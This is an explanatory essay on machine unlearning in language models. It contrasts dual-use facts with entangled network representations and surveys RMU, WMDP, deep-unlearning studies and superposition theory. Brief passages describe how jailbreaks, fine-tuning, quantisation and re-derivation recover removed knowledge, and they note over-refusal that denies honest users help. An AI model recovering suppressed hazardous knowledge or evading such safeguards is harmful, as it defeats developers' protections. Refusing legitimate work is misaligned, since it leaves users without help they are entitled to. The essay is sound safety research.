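# Two reasons harmful knowledge is hard to remove from AI models: dual-use facts and entangled networks

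## What unlearning is and two explanations of its failures

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. The models discussed here are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of web text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They store what they learn in millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers don't write facts into such a model by hand, so they can't remove a fact by deleting a line. Instead, they usually have to train the model a little further in a way that damages the unwanted knowledge and spares everything else.

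Machine unlearning began with privacy. Laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people demand the erasure of their data, but deleting a record from a database doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds copyright and security as motives, and gives the standard definition for the simple case, in which someone wants part of the training data removed. Unlearning is exact if it yields the same distribution of models as training from scratch on the remaining data. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters. Retraining a large model for every request would cost far too much, so most methods aim for a weaker standard.

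Harmful knowledge fits this definition badly. A medical record is one document, but the ability to help someone build a weapon may come from thousands, most of them harmless on their own. Xu and colleagues note that the developer may not know which documents those are. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning and controlling capabilities much harder, because a capability arises from many pieces of knowledge combined.

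Developers want unlearning anyway because the alternatives have known weaknesses. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge in place, and users keep finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that get around the refusal. Data filtering leaves chosen material out before training, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, point out that an attacker can put the material back by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small set of texts. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, add that developers often have little control over what enters web-scale data, and that filtering out a concept with good and bad uses removes the good uses too. If a model truly lacks the knowledge, a jailbreak can't extract it. Li and colleagues make that case mainly for companies that keep the weights on their own servers, and their threat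 model doesn't cover an attacker who fine-tunes the model after the unlearning.

### Forgetting against keeping

In practice the developer works with two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of the knowledge to remove, and the retain set holds examples of the knowledge to keep. Most methods then look for new parameters that make a weighted sum as small as possible. In a simplified form of the notation that Xu and colleagues use, the sum is

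J = a·F + b·R + c·M

where F is low when the model has forgotten the forget set, R is the ordinary prediction error on the retain set, and M (which some methods omit) measures how far the parameters have moved from their original values. The developer chooses the weights a, b and c, and the choice is awkward. A large a buys more forgetting at the price of collateral damage, the loss of knowledge that the developer meant to keep. A large b protects that knowledge and tends to let some of the harmful material survive. A single run gives one point on a graph of forgetting against damage; many runs with different settings trace the best bargain that a given method can strike on a given model.

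A developer wants the model to keep every fact outside the target, but no retain set, the list of examples of what to keep, comes near to covering them all. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) distinguish two failures: under-forgetting, when the knowledge resurfaces as soon as someone rephrases the question, and over-forgetting, when the model loses unrelated knowledge as well. They conclude that the retain set in effect defines the forget set. A developer who leaves virology out of the retain set has therefore treated it as something to forget, perhaps without noticing.

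### Gradient ascent and RMU

Gradient ascent is the obvious method to try. Ordinary training computes a loss for each passage, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each parameter, and takes a small step that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent instead takes steps that raise the loss on the forget set, so the model gets steadily worse at predicting those passages. But a model can get worse at predicting a passage about anthrax in many ways, including by losing its general command of English. Barez and colleagues report that plain gradient ascent degrades unrelated knowledge along with the target knowledge and can make the whole model collapse.

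The usual fix is to also train the model normally on the retain set at the same time, but this may not help much. Kale and Harris fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on pairs of harmful and harmless answers about the same concepts, then used this combined method to remove the harmful half. They scored how closely the model's continuations matched the original answers, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The score fell from 0.69 to 0.02 on the harmful answers, but it also fell from 0.75 to 0.05 on the harmless ones.

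Li and colleagues introduced the other standard method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which works on the inside of the network rather than on its output. As text passes through a model, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. RMU starts with the choice of one layer and of a random direction u, which then stays fixed. Write h(t) for the layer's activation on token t, and h₀(t) for the activation in the original model. The two losses, averaged over tokens, are

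forget loss = ‖h(t) − c·u‖²
retain loss = ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

The forget loss pulls activations on harmful text towards a point along the random direction, at a distance set by c. The retain loss keeps activations on other text where they were. Training minimises the forget loss plus a multiple of the retain loss, and in practice it changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. Later layers then receive something close to nonsense for harmful text and their usual input for other text.

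This was a clear advance. Li and colleagues had built a multiple-choice test for the purpose, called WMDP, on which guessing gives 25%. On its hazardous-biology part, the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, dropped from 63.7% to 31.2%. Its general-knowledge score barely changed, from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its scores on introductory virology and computer security, the ordinary subjects closest to the hazardous ones, dropped a great deal. The retain set may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues had collected texts on biology and computing for it but used general Wikipedia text instead, because RMU worked better when the retain set did not resemble the forget set. Similar texts risked teaching the model again what it had just lost.

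### Two explanations and a case between them

There are two quite different reasons why removing weapons knowledge might take virology with it.

One explanation is dual-use overlap, which means that the same facts or skills serve both harmful and harmless ends, whatever system stores them. A locksmith who can open a door without its key knows what a burglar needs to know, and could not forget it and still do the job. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) gives the example of vaccine development, which relies on facts that also lower the barrier to creating biological threats. *Blind Refusal* (2026) proposes a criterion for deciding which knowledge is dangerous in this way, namely whether someone could take the dangerous part of a helpful answer and use it to do harm in a completely different context. Methods for defeating locks and alarms, exploiting software flaws and handling harmful biological agents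 all meet it. The criterion covers only the danger, though, and to be dual-use the same knowledge must also have a harmless use.

The rival explanation is representational entanglement, in which two bodies of knowledge share parameters, processing or activation directions in a particular network. Similarly, if someone short of paper writes a recipe on the back of a bank statement, shredding the statement also destroys the recipe. The two are unrelated, and a second sheet of paper would have prevented the loss.

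Something like this happens in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explores this effect. If harmful knowledge shared directions with Korean, an update that weakened that knowledge could also garble the model's Korean.

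The literature does not always separate the two explanations. *TOFU* (2024), an early benchmark for unlearning, uses the phrase "knowledge entanglement" for the tendency of models to forget other things unexpectedly when they forget one. The phrase describes the symptom without identifying its cause. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two explanations, attributing "concept bleeding" both to vocabulary and reasoning shared by hazardous and benign tasks and to updates that spread through shared weights.

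The two explanations are easy to confuse because there is a case between them, in which two subjects may share a component inside the network because they have something in common. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains the idea with coloured shapes. A network can represent a red square by activating a unit for "red" and a unit for "square". A red circle then uses the same "red" unit because it is also red. Olah calls this composition and contrasts it with superposition, in which unrelated things can share units just to save room.

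Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, draw much the same distinction in language models. Marine biology and abstract algebra almost never appear in the same text, so a network can reuse the same dimensions for both and use context to tell them apart. The days of the week, by contrast, may share a region of the space because they form a cycle, which the shared geometry represents. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes models with both kinds of overlap, some reflecting real correlations in the data and some that the network has to filter out as noise.

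Shared components make unlearning difficult even for very simple facts. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) studied a model unlearning that the capital of France is Paris. By their measure, this disrupts the fact that the capital of Spain is Madrid 84% as strongly. The measure compares the directions of the weight changes that the two facts produce, not how often the model gets Madrid wrong. They suggest that a model can make "Paris" less likely by losing the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the rule that an answer should follow the word "is". They think unlearning hazardous biology probably disrupts many harmless biological concepts in the same way.

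The facts that Paris is the capital of France and Madrid is the capital of Spain both use the notion of a capital, so it is sensible for a network to learn that notion once and use it for both. That makes the two facts more closely related than a recipe and a bank statement. They are still not a case of dual-use overlap, because a person can forget one capital and remember the other.

### The fixed-data test

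To tell whether damage from unlearning is due to the network or to the world, we can compare the network with a hypothetical one that is better organised. Both have the same training text, forget set and retain set. The hypothetical network has learned the same things and performs just as well before unlearning, but arranges its knowledge differently inside. Damage is due to the network if it would not occur in the better organised one, and due to the world if it would occur in any network.

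If the bank statement had its own sheet, the recipe would survive, so that loss is due to the storage. Rearranging the locksmith's memory, however, would not stop the skill of opening doors from being useful to burglars. Shared components are harder to classify. Madrid would survive in a network that stored each capital where a developer could erase it separately from the notion of a capital, so the damage to Madrid is due to the network, even though the resemblance that led to the sharing is real. But if a harmful skill consisted only of the shared component, there would be no separate part to erase, and no arrangement would help. Whether a different arrangement would help therefore depends largely on how much of a dangerous capability is specific to it.

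Requiring the imagined network to perform just as well rules out a trivial solution. A network could in principle keep a separate copy of all of chemistry for every subject that uses chemistry. It would probably unlearn very cleanly, but it would need far more room and have to learn everything many times over. Olah associates composition with a network's ability to generalise, so some sharing is a large part of what makes models useful. Keeping the forget set fixed ensures that losses the developer asked for aren't attributed to either explanation. If a developer puts all of biology in the forget set, for example, the loss of harmless biology is part of the request.

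Nobody can carry out the test in full, because nobody can try every possible network. An experiment can still show that facts about the world did not make the damage unavoidable, if it finds one network that avoids the damage with the same data and the same competence. But even if a hundred networks all suffer the damage, an untried one might still avoid it, so attributing a loss to the world requires an argument about the knowledge itself.

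### The failures to explain

Eight kinds of failure recur in work on harmful knowledge. Some are failures of unlearning itself, and others are failures of safeguards used alongside it or in its place.

1. Damage to unrelated knowledge. The model gets worse at things that have no connection with the forget set, as it does under plain gradient ascent.

2. Damage to adjacent domains. An adjacent domain is harmless subject matter close to what the developer is removing, such as medicine when biology goes. *TOFU* had models forget invented authors and found that, in a typical run, performance on the rest fell in order of closeness: sharply for the other invented authors and less for real ones.

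3. Quick relearning. Further training brings the knowledge back, often with little effort. Sondej and Yang cite experiments from 2024 by Deeb and Roger, in which training on a completely independent set of facts was enough to recover facts that a model had supposedly unlearned.

4. Suppression, in which the model stops showing knowledge that is still in its weights. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4-bit numbers, a routine way to make it cheaper to run. Rounding the weights teaches a model nothing about pathogens, so whatever comes back must have been there all along.

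5. Re-derivation from what was kept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reconstructs security exploits by combining basic programming concepts.

6. Re-supply through documents or search. Many models now work with search tools, document stores and long-term memories, and Xu and colleagues warn that any of these can hand back what the developer took out of the weights.

7. Leakage from unlabelled data. Labels follow documents or topics, and knowledge does not. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, sorted Wikipedia by topic and suspect that their articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment contain biology that nobody had labelled as biology.

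8. Refusal of legitimate users. *Mark, Don't Erase* reports that refusal training makes models refuse too much. Unlearning can leave honest users just as empty-handed, and Li and colleagues concede that removing security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers.

After unlearning, a model may recover a fact quickly because the fact was only suppressed, or because the model kept related knowledge that makes the fact easy to relearn. The speed of recovery alone is not enough to distinguish suppression from relearning.

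### What different studies vary

According to Wybitul and colleagues, the three main ingredients of an unlearning run are the model, the data and the unlearning algorithm. Studies of entanglement differ in which of these they change, and this choice greatly affects what they can show.

*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) compared three ways of dividing examples into a forget set and a retain set. The divisions had low, medium and high entanglement, as measured in the model's internal representations, and every algorithm did worse when entanglement was high. This result is suggestive, but it fits both explanations, because moving examples between the sets may change how much the sets overlap in subject matter as well as how closely the network stores them.

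Other researchers keep the model and the data the same and change the algorithm. Sondej and Yang use a method that removes widely shared directions before it computes each update. If a new algorithm does less damage on the same model and data, the data cannot have forced the extra damage that the old algorithm did. This result is hopeful because a developer may be able to work around a badly organised network without building a better one. It is weaker as evidence about causes, because two algorithms usually differ in several ways at once and each difference may contribute to the improvement.

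Changing only the model comes closest to the fixed-data test, but it is also the hardest to arrange, because researchers have to control how entangled a network is rather than just measure it. Wybitul and colleagues trained six small models on the same English Wikipedia, with biology increasingly separated from everything else, and ran the same three unlearning algorithms on each. They caution that changing the entanglement required changing the training procedure, which may have changed other things about the models as well.

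## Theory of dual-use facts: what any system must lose

No experiment can show that a loss was unavoidable, so the argument for dual-use overlap rests on what a dangerous task requires, what else those requirements are useful for, and which facts follow from others. None of this depends on whether directions in a network overlap.

### Three degrees of overlap

People call knowledge dual-use in at least three different situations, and the amount that any system must lose differs between them.

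The simplest case is a shared fact, which has both harmful and harmless uses. A list of deadly mushrooms helps a forager avoid them and a poisoner choose one, so deleting the list to stop the poisoner also takes it away from the forager.

In other cases, the harmless and harmful purposes require some of the same knowledge, but the harmful one also requires something more. A picture restorer and a forger both need to know how painters of the period mixed their colours, but only the forger needs to know how to fake a record of past owners. This overlap doesn't by itself force a system to lose useful knowledge. If the harmful purpose really requires the additional knowledge, the system can block it by forgetting only that and keeping what the two purposes share.

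Finally, there is harmful inference, where each item is harmless on its own but someone can draw a dangerous conclusion from several of them. Removing the conclusion helps little if the premises remain.

### A toxicity predictor in reverse

A widely discussed 2022 study is close to a pure example of a shared fact. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues wrote it after a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company, to explain how someone might misuse its drug-discovery software. The software invents molecules and scores them with models that predict their properties. Normally a molecule gains points for predicted activity against a disease and loses points for predicted toxicity. For the conference, the researchers changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity also earned points.

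According to the study's account, which the company's chief executive, Ekins, reproduces in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, in less than six hours the software produced 40,000 molecules that met the chosen score, including many known chemical warfare agents. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) notes that nobody made any of these molecules. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, concludes that the study showed how easily someone can redirect such a search but left open whether the new molecules were toxic.

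The study involved neither a language model nor unlearning, but it clearly shows how the same knowledge can serve both good and harmful uses. A toxicity predictor in effect ranks molecules from safe to deadly. A drug designer can use that ranking to find safe molecules, and a poisoner can use it to find deadly ones. If a developer scrambles the ranking, both of them lose it, however the software stores it.

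Even so, the overlap isn't quite total. A drug designer needs to know whether a molecule is too toxic to use, but rarely how far it exceeds the limit. A predictor that gave every molecule beyond some limit the same score would still serve the designer, but it would be much less help to a poisoner looking for the most toxic ones. People who develop antidotes might miss the lost detail. So before anyone concludes that a fact's harmful and harmless uses are inseparable, it is worth asking whether the harmless use needs the full fact or only a coarser version of it.

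### When harmless facts imply a harmful one

Suppose facts A and B together imply C, and only C is harmful. To remove C, a developer must also remove A or B, or stop the model from combining them.

Stopping the model from reasoning is a bad option, because a model that couldn't combine two facts would be useless for most purposes. The developer could try to make the model reason normally about everything except A and B, but a rule with an exception is probably harder to teach than one without. Neither measure stops a user who asks about A and B in separate questions and works out C alone, so the remaining option is to remove A or B.

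How much the system loses depends on what else A and B are used for. Suppose an art gallery has a computer assistant that answers staff questions, and wants it to forget one fact, T, that nobody is watching the pictures at 2 a.m. The assistant also knows five harmless facts, shown here with invented counts of the ordinary jobs that depend on each.

| Fact | Harmless uses |
|---|---|
| A. Only one guard works at night | 3 (payroll, fire register, insurance) |
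| B. The guard is in the canteen at 2 a.m. | 1 (passing on messages) |
| C. The canteen serves its night meal at 2 a.m. | 3 (cleaners, drivers, kitchen staff) |
| D. The guard always eats the night meal there | 1 (catering numbers) |
| E. The motion sensors never register anyone in the gallery at 2 a.m. | 2 (lighting, energy bills) |

T follows from A and B, and also from E alone. B follows from C and D. If the developer deletes only T, anyone can work it out again. Deleting T, B and E loses three harmless uses and still fails, because B can be worked out from C and D, and then T from A and B. Deleting T, A and E works but loses five uses. The working removal that loses the fewest uses is T, B, D and E, which loses four out of ten, even though it deletes one more fact. Rearranging the assistant's memory would not reduce the loss below four. By the fixed-data test, then, four lost uses are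 due to the facts themselves, and any further losses are due to the assistant or the developer's method.

### Experiments on deep unlearning

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) turned this reasoning into a test. K is the set of facts a model knows, R is a set of inference rules, and Ω(K, R) is everything that follows from K by repeated use of R. A method that removes the set of facts U has deeply unlearned a target if the target no longer follows from the remaining facts, that is, if it is not in Ω(K∖U, R). U is minimal if removing only part of it would not deeply unlearn the target. A target can have several minimal sets, as T does in the gallery.

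Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birthplaces and jobs, and collected 48 rules of kinship. One rule is that if Camila's husband is Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child. This ignores stepchildren but is adequate for a test. They fine-tuned four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the facts, then tried to remove family facts one at a time with four unlearning methods. They scored each attempt on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, measured on the minimal set it came closest to removing. Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that survived.

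Gradient ascent could remove the target fact itself with little other damage. Deep unlearning was much harder. It sometimes required removing more than ten facts for one target, and no method averaged at least 0.8 on both accuracy and recall. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, from gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B.

These results suggest that connected facts can be separated. Ten facts are less than 2% of the 700, so the rules of kinship required only a small loss. The accuracy score excludes the minimal set, so an ideal method would have scored 1 on both measures. Gradient ascent destroyed 23% of the remaining facts, none of which had to be removed. Family facts were damaged more than biographical ones, although most of the lost family facts didn't have to be removed either.

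The rules that link real facts are less exact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. These facts make it only probable that Mount Fuji is a volcano, because meteorites form craters too, but a probable answer may be all a user wants.

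Wei and colleagues chose 200 facts that each of two models already knew, ran five unlearning methods, and then asked about related facts up to three steps away. A stronger language model judged from 0 to 5 how well the surviving facts supported the target. In most settings, unlearning looked at least 20% less effective by this standard than in a test that asked only about the target. Some of these percentages mean little because the method had barely worked, but the gap also appears where it did work. In one run on Qwen2.5-7B, effectiveness was 0.61 in the target-only test and 0.46 when related facts were included, on a scale where 1 is complete removal. When a model kept over 80% of the knowledge around a target, it usually kept most of the supporting facts too, as we would expect from the inference argument.

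An obvious remedy is to choose which supporting facts to remove. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried this on two larger models with facts about the Harry Potter novels. For each of 100 target facts, they searched for chains of facts that supported it. They compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact found, and the targets with a minimum cut, which breaks every chain found while removing as little as possible. The table gives their results for negative preference optimisation, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, combined with ordinary training on a retain set. The forgetting column shows how much the supporting chains weakened, and the other columns show how often the model's answers to questions about nearby facts stayed the same.

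| Forget set | Forgetting, Qwen3.5-27B | Nearby answers unchanged | Forgetting, Gemma4-31B | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets alone | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut achieves most of the forgetting with a fraction of the damage. Much of the damage in the middle row therefore came from trying to remove too much, and a developer could avoid it without changing the network's design. It is hard to say how much of the remaining damage the facts themselves made unavoidable, because a nearby fact for one target may be a supporting fact for another, in which case its loss was part of the request.

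The method has two limitations. It uses the model's confidence in a fact to measure how much is lost by removing it, but a model may be very confident of something useless. It is also less effective when there are more facts to remove. Average forgetting fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search missed more of the supporting chains, and a dangerous body of knowledge could easily contain more than 200 facts.

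### A floor on the loss

Often one fact makes another more likely without implying it, and the arguments so far have mostly left out such cases. One of the models that Wei and colleagues tested seemed to have forgotten which architects designed an office complex in Toronto, but it still linked the architects' firm with the company that owns the complex. That link strongly suggests who designed the complex but doesn't prove it. Information theory can measure the loss in such cases.

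Let X be the harmful content, Y the harmless content, and Z whatever the system still holds after the removal. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, measured in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which learning X reduces that uncertainty, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains. Suppose the removal is perfect, so that Z carries no information about X and I(Z;X) = 0. Then

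I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;X,Y)
= I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X)
= I(Z;Y|X)
≤ H(Y|X)
= H(Y) − I(X;Y)

The first line holds because Z contains at least as much information about X and Y together as about Y alone. The second line splits that joint information into what Z contains about X and what it adds about Y once X is known. Perfect removal makes the first part zero, and the second part can't exceed the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. So the system must lose at least I(X;Y) bits about the harmless content, however it stores information.

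For example, suppose X and Y are fair coin tosses that agree 90% of the time. They share 0.531 bits of information, so at most 0.469 of Y's one bit can remain.

The formula gives only the minimum loss, and in this example the actual loss is a good deal larger. Suppose the system records Y whenever the two bits differ and in a random ninth of the cases where they agree, and otherwise leaves a blank. Each possible record (1, 0 or blank) then occurs equally often with either value of X, so the record reveals nothing about X. But it contains Y in only 20% of cases, which amounts to 0.2 bits, and no other scheme does better.

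*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies the closely related problem of removing one concept, such as a person's gender, from a numerical representation. Perfect erasure again means zero mutual information with the concept. The paper gives conditions under which this is possible and an upper limit on how much other information can survive. It also considers erasure that leaves a little information about the concept. In the notation used here, a leak of ε bits about X raises the ceiling on I(Z;Y) by at most ε, so in the coin example a leak of 0.1 bits would raise it from 0.469 to at most 0.569.

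These results are highly idealised. Entropy applies to things that could have turned out differently. Since a settled fact of chemistry could not, we have to imagine a range of possible facts and assign each a probability. It isn't obvious where those probabilities would come from. Entropy also gives all bits equal weight, whether they concern a vaccine or the colour of its packaging.

More seriously, mutual information doesn't account for effort. If C follows from A and B only after years of calculation, a system that holds A and B still counts as holding C in full. A developer might be content with such a system, so the floor is too strict in this case. It can also be too lenient. A system that stores only whether X and Y agree carries no information about X on its own, so the removal counts as perfect. But anyone who looks up Y in a textbook can combine the two and recover X exactly.

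### How narrow dangerous knowledge is

Some people conclude from this that unlearning can't remove dangerous capabilities and leave the rest, because capabilities are almost always dual-use. A programmer who writes secure code has to understand how attackers break insecure code, and a doctor who prescribes the right dose knows what the wrong one would do. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) agree that most fundamental capabilities are dual-use. They also discuss an objection they call the "Futility of Removal", which holds that knowledge in large models is too diffuse and interconnected for anyone to remove the hazards without harming general reasoning. "Interconnected" could describe either the facts or the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that removal is still worthwhile if attackers then need more resources to get at the knowledge, because most have only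 limited ones.

A more direct reply is that nobody needs to remove all of biology or computer security. The dangerous part may be a small, specific subset with few harmless uses.

The sweeping claim seems hasty, because every harmful project depends on dual-use groundwork, including those that one missing fact would stop. A burglar who opens a safe with its combination must be able to read numbers and turn a dial, and both abilities are dual-use. Yet if the burglar forgets the combination, the safe stays shut and nobody else loses anything. Unlearning is ruled out only if every necessary ingredient either has substantial harmless uses or follows from things that do. Skill at finding flaws in software plausibly meets that condition, but many individual facts don't.

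But the direct reply also has two weaknesses. First, a narrow fact may still have a harmless use in defence. An archivist who checks records of past owners needs to know how to fake one, as the forger in the earlier example does. Second, a narrow fact may be only one of many ways to do the same harm. Barez and colleagues warn that a model which has lost one route to a harmful substance might find another that starts from different materials. Blocking each route might require only a small removal, but blocking many would remove much more.

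How much a system must lose depends largely on how easily someone can work out the dangerous part from the rest. The combination of a safe is arbitrary and shares no information with anything else, so a system could forget it without losing anything else. The general principles of locks are at the other extreme. Results that people could only get by long trial and error in a laboratory are probably more like the combination, and results that follow from textbook theory are more like the principles. Dangerous biology and chemistry presumably contain both kinds. We can't learn the proportion from the deep-unlearning experiments, because they used invented families, encyclopaedia facts and Harry Potter.

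The proportion also changes with the reasoner. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, adding rules to R can only enlarge Ω(K, R). A removal that stops a weak reasoner from deducing a fact may therefore fail against a stronger one, and the smallest removal that works can only stay the same or grow. Three of their four methods did better on the larger models, but that result doesn't test this point, because they used the same 48 rules for every model and so didn't measure any new inferences that a better reasoner might draw. If models keep getting better at reasoning, some knowledge that is narrow enough to remove today will become too broad to remove.

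Biologists could do a count like the gallery's for a real hazard, listing its harmless uses and the ways it could be derived. That would do more to settle this dispute than further argument, but the list would be dangerous to publish.

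## Theory of superposition: what one network loses and another need not

The information bound on dual-use facts applies to every system, but networks often lose more than the bound requires. Part of this extra loss depends on how each network arranges its knowledge. Nobody can fully see that arrangement in a large language model, so much of the theory comes from networks small enough to inspect in full.

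### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. Elhage and colleagues admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. The usual hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. The activation for a passage is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Famous evidence comes from early word models, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

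A later layer can read a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction. If all the directions are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), this picks up only that feature. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d orthogonal directions. If a network represents more than d features, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Researchers call this interference.

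Networks can tolerate interference because most features are sparse, or absent from most inputs. Suppose a network must store two features, with strengths x₁ and x₂, in a single number. It can store h = x₁ − x₂ and read the features back with ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU(h) gives the first feature and ReLU(−h) gives the second, and both are exactly right unless the two features occur together. If the features occur independently and each is present in half of all inputs, they coincide in a third of the inputs that contain either, but that share falls below 3% if each is present in only 5% of inputs.

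The ReLU is essential here. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a purely linear readout would miss at least half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on a larger version of this task. The input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then recover it:

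h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The network uses the same directions for storing and for reading, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the average of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, chosen by the experimenter.

We can see why a network would or would not use superposition by first leaving out the ReLU. The loss then behaves like

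Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum is the penalty for leaving features out, and the second is the penalty for interference. In this linear network, storing more than m features never reduces the total penalty, so the network stores the m most important and leaves out the rest. Adding the ReLU shrinks the second penalty. When only one feature is present, the ReLU turns any negative interference into zero, so it adds no penalty. A slightly negative offset lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too.

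Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Further experiments suggested that networks switch between such arrangements quite suddenly as sparsity changes.

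### Deleting one corner of a pentagon

Suppose a developer wants to remove one of the five features, and its direction is the unit vector u. A simple edit is to replace every activation h with h − (h·u)u, which removes the component along u. Another unit vector at an angle θ to u loses a fraction cos²θ of its squared length, and its readout along its own direction weakens by the same fraction.

In a regular pentagon, the two nearest features are at 72 degrees to u and lose 9.5% each. The other two are at 144 degrees and lose 65.5% each. Removing one feature therefore also removes the equivalent of 1.5 others. This total understates the damage, because only one dimension is left. On each side of u, the features at 72 and 144 degrees now point in the same direction, so the network can no longer distinguish between them.

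Deleting a feature does the most damage to the features that interfered with it least in normal use. When two features are 144 degrees apart, their interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it. Two features in opposite directions barely interfere with each other, yet deleting one deletes both. Training arranges features for accurate prediction, and the resulting arrangement can be very poorly suited to deleting one feature without damaging others.

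Some of the damage occurs because the edit is crude. If the developer deleted the part along u only when h·u is positive, the features at 144 degrees would survive intact whenever they occurred alone. The developer could do better still by setting the column of W for the unwanted feature to zero. The network would then never store that feature, and the others would lose nothing. This is easy in the toy model because the inputs are the features themselves. In a language model, the inputs to a layer are usually directions packed into the previous layer, so the developer has no separate column to erase. Later research on unlearning tries to approximate this result by confining edits to chosen directions.

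By the fixed-data test, all of the damage is due to the network. With five dimensions, each feature would have its own axis, and the developer could delete any one feature without damaging the others.

### When small overlaps add up

Layers in language models have thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly orthogonal. A random unit vector's squared overlaps with the d axes sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d, or about 0.02% in 4,096 dimensions. Deleting one direction should therefore do almost nothing to any particular unrelated feature. The total damage across all features may still be considerable. If a million features share those dimensions evenly, one deletion removes about 244 features' worth of squared length, spread across all of them.

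The small overlaps matter more if the developer deletes many directions. Deleting k orthogonal directions removes k/d of an unrelated feature on average, so deleting 41 directions removes 1% of it and deleting 410 removes 10%. Nobody knows how many directions a subject like hazardous biology occupies, but it seems very unlikely to be only one or two.

Interference also depends on whether the overlaps cancel. A typical overlap in 4,096 dimensions, before squaring, is 1/64. If 40 unrelated features are present at once and their overlaps have random signs, the interference in a readout is typically about 10% of full strength. If the overlaps all have the same sign, it is 62.5%. Something similar may happen when an unlearning method sums its updates over thousands of harmful passages. The effects of details specific to each passage tend to cancel, while the effects of what the passages share,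 including ordinary English, add up in full. This may be partly why plain gradient ascent is so destructive.

In *TOFU*, the closer a subject was to the forget set, the more the models lost. Completely random overlaps can't explain this pattern, because unlearning would then damage every unrelated subject about equally. Related features must therefore overlap in some other way.

### Related features

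Elhage and colleagues also trained toy models on features that always occur together, and found that the network arranges these features according to how much room it has. If there is enough room, it makes them orthogonal. If there is less, it places them side by side. When room is most limited, it merges two features a and b into the single direction (a + b)/√2 and discards the difference between them. Features that never occur together tend to end up in opposite directions.

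In one experiment, a network had two dimensions to represent three pairs of features, and the two features in each pair always occurred together. The network kept all six features distinct when each pair was present in at most 5% of inputs, but merged the features in every pair when each pair was present in more than about a quarter.

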